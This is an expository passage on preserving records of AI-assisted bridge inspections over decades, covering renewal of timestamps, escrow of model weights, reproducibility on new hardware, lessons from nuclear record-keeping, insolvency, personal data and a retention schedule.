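An archive can protect an old signature by obtaining a timestamp, in which an independent authority signs the record's fingerprint and the date. The authority's own signature will age too, so the archive has to renew the timestamp. Under the IETF's *RFC 4998*, an internet standard, it obtains a new timestamp that covers the data and all its earlier timestamps before the old method fails. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the standard, distinguished two kinds of renewal, which the bridge might use as follows:

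1. In year 3, an authority timestamps the engineer's record with an RSA signature.
2. In year 8, RSA is nearing retirement. The archive takes a fingerprint of the first timestamp and has an authority sign it with a newer method. This is the simple kind of renewal.
3. In year 20, experts begin to doubt the function that produces the fingerprints. The archive calculates new fingerprints from the records themselves, together with both earlier timestamps, and has an authority sign the result. This takes more work, because the archive has to read every record again.

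If a forger breaks the RSA key in year 15, the second timestamp still shows that the record existed in year 8. But if the archive had not added the second timestamp until year 16, it would prove only that the record existed then, and someone could already have forged it.

The archive may not know when a method has failed, since whoever discovers a weakness can keep it secret. It should therefore renew early and keep evidence that doesn't depend on signatures. If the insurer has held a fingerprint of the record since year 3, as suggested earlier, a broken RSA key would not help a forger change the record without detection.

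Renewal takes little work because one timestamp can cover many records. *RFC 4998* (Gondrom, 2007) describes how the archive arranges the records' fingerprints in a tree. The archive combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains, which the authority signs. To check one record among 1,024, an investigator needs ten other fingerprints from the tree. For about a million records, the investigator needs only 20.

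### Keeping a model that can run again

Many AI models run only on the provider's servers. When the provider retires version 6.2, every customer loses it at once, and an investigator who finds "version 6.2" in the bridge's records can no longer test it. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment is unusually strong, but a bridge may outlast the company, and preserving the weights does not give customers access to them.

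The usual remedy is escrow, which means leaving a copy with an independent agent. The deposit should contain the model's weights, the program that runs them, the code that crops and resizes photographs, the settings, and the exact versions of all supporting software. The agent should install everything on a clean computer to find any missing component, which is easy to replace in year 1 but may be impossible to replace in year 25.

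A small image model would be easy to store. With 300 million weights at two bytes each, a version takes 600 megabytes, so the 67 versions in the earlier example would fit into about 40 gigabytes. A general-purpose model with a trillion weights takes two terabytes per version and needs costly hardware to run. Its provider may also refuse to deposit it. An owner who expects to need reruns therefore has good reason to prefer a smaller model, or one whose weights anyone can download.

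Even a complete copy may give slightly different results on new hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result, and a different chip may add numbers in a different order. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting the large number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The effect on a defect score is usually tiny, but a score that moves from 30.01 to 29.99 falls below the bridge's cut-off and disappears from the engineer's list. Some generative models also choose among possible outputs at random, so the same question can produce different answers even on the same machine.

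Stored test cases show how far a restored copy can be trusted. While version 6.2 is in service, the owner saves 200 photographs with the scores it gives them. If the restored copy reproduces all 200 scores to within a tenth of a point in year 25, investigators can place some trust in its score for a new photograph. The saved photographs should include some that scored close to the cut-off, where small differences matter most.

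### When the model no longer runs

Investigators can still establish a good deal without the model, provided the owner kept the decision record and the test cases.

| Question in year 25 | Can investigators answer it without the model? |
|---|---|
| What score did the model give the crack? | Yes, from the saved output |
| What did the engineer see? | Yes, from the saved image of her screen |
| Was the crack visible in the photograph? | Yes, by looking at it |
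| Did the model tend to underrate cracks near bearings? | Partly, if the test cases include enough of them |
| Would a sharper photograph have changed the score? | No |
| Why did the model give that score? | Rarely, and a working copy might not settle it either |

Saved records mostly help investigators assess the engineer and the owner, whose conduct should be judged by what they knew at the time. A provider's responsibility is harder to judge because it may depend on how the model behaves in cases nobody saved. If the model is lost, investigators could therefore have little evidence about the provider's conduct, even with a detailed account of the engineer's.

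### What nuclear operators preserve

Nuclear operators have the longest experience of keeping technical records for an installation's whole life. NQA-1, a quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, separates lifetime records from those that operators may discard earlier. A record belongs in the lifetime group if it would be of significant value for any of these purposes:

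- showing that an item can operate safely
- maintaining, repairing, replacing or modifying it
- finding the cause of an accident or malfunction
- providing a baseline for later inspections

The engineer's decision to defer the beam repair would qualify on at least the second and third grounds. The test is based on a record's future use, so it works for AI records even though it was written with paper certificates and weld inspections in mind.

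Radioactive waste repositories need records for far longer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory across generations* (2011), a collective statement by waste management specialists, concluded from experience that organisations must actively manage records and knowledge from the start of a programme. The agency then ran an international project on how to do so.

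The project could not assume that the institutions holding the records would survive. Repository operators expect to rely on national archives, museums and libraries, but Jacobs (2015), in *Archival and museum curatorship challenges for RK&M preservation*, identified the longevity of both these institutions and the pieces in their collections as problems. The project's final report, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019), therefore offers 35 preservation mechanisms and guidance on combining them, so that a society need not depend on any one.

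In a companion report, the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) proposed a Set of Essential Records, a selection of the documents that later generations would need to understand a repository and make decisions about it. A bridge owner could compile a similar set of perhaps 100 pages: drawings of the bridge as built, its weight limits, every open deferral with its conditions, and a guide to where the other records are. Copies could go to the highway authority, the insurer and a public archive. A new operator might read a set this short, but probably not several terabytes of files.

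Repositories offer methods for keeping records usable, but nobody has yet tested these methods over centuries. Repositories also have regulators and dedicated funding, which many bridges lack.

### Sale, insolvency and cost

The buyer of a bridge may receive all the files and still be unable to use them, because it also needs the encryption keys, the software licences and the right to copy photographs that a drone company may own. Before completing the purchase, the buyer's engineers should open a random sample of old records on their own computers and try to follow a few decisions from start to finish.

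Insolvency is more dangerous because there may be nobody looking after the records. If an insolvent owner stops paying for online storage, the provider may close the account and delete the contents. A full copy should therefore be kept with the public authority that would take over the bridge, or with an archive that the owner has paid in advance.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act keeps a bankrupt provider's technical documentation available to national authorities but gives the bridge owner no right to see it. US bankruptcy law lets a customer keep using software it has already licensed and can preserve the customer's rights under a related escrow agreement. Both protections help less if the model ran only on the provider's servers.

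The owner who pays for good records may not be the one who benefits. A company that plans to sell the bridge in year 15 has little reason to pay for records that an investigation might need in year 60. Storage is cheap, since 6,000 photographs of 10 megabytes each at every annual inspection would come to six terabytes over a century. Most of the cost is staff time for checking files, converting formats and renewing timestamps. If this costs £10,000 a year in today's money, a fund that earns 2 per cent above inflation would need about £430,000 at the outset to last 100 years. A government that licenses a private bridge could require such a fund, as some do for decommissioning. Otherwise each owner can pay the annual cost, with a clause in every sale contract that requires the next owner to do the same.

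### Personal data

European data protection law, however, lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it. The bridge's records contain the engineer's name and working habits, and the drone photographs may show faces and number plates. Article 19 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, makes the period for keeping logs subject to other laws, particularly data protection law.

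The conflict between data protection and long-term record keeping is limited. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties, legal claims and archiving in the public interest, so an engineer could not normally have her name removed from a deferral that is still in force. The owner has a much weaker case for keeping a passer-by's face in a photograph, and should blur it when the photograph arrives. Detailed tracking of the engineer's clicks has little value after a few years if the decision record shows when she opened the case and when she decided. EU data protection law does not cover the dead, so it may no longer apply to her name by year 80.

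Gondrom explains that an archive can delete one record from a timestamped tree without affecting the proof for the rest, because it keeps the deleted record's fingerprint. If the record was short, someone might guess its contents and check the guess against the fingerprint. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the record before calculating the fingerprint, then deleting that value along with the record.

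### A retention schedule

Different records need to be kept for different periods. This schedule for the bridge bases them on how long the structure lasts and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The 15-year period matches the English limit for claims over hidden damage to property, and an owner elsewhere would use the local limit.

| Record | If an error could endanger people | If an error could cause only minor damage |
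|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Demolition plus 15 years | Repair plus 15 years |
| Photographs and measurements | Demolition plus 15 years | Repair plus 15 years |
| Changes to the cut-off | Demolition plus 15 years | Demolition plus 15 years |
| Test cases with their outputs | Demolition plus 15 years | 15 years after the version retires |
| Model and supporting software | 15 years after the repair of the last defect that the version helped to defer | Two years after the version retires |
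| Automatic log | As long as the decision record | Two years |
| Detailed tracking of clicks | Three years, or until any investigation ends | One year |

The photographs in the left-hand column should include every image of a load-bearing part, even those in which the model found nothing. If the model missed a crack in year 3, there will be no decision record, and an unmarked photograph may be the only evidence that the crack was there.

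Most of the periods begin with an event, such as a repair. If they began on the date of the record, a deferral from year 3 would expire in year 18 with the crack still in the beam. Defects can also change category. If a minor crack spreads towards a bearing, its whole history should move to the left-hand column, so the software must check for open or worsening defects before it deletes anything. A named records manager should approve each deletion and keep a list of what was deleted and why, so that an investigator in year 25 can tell whether a missing record was discarded on schedule or removed after an accident.
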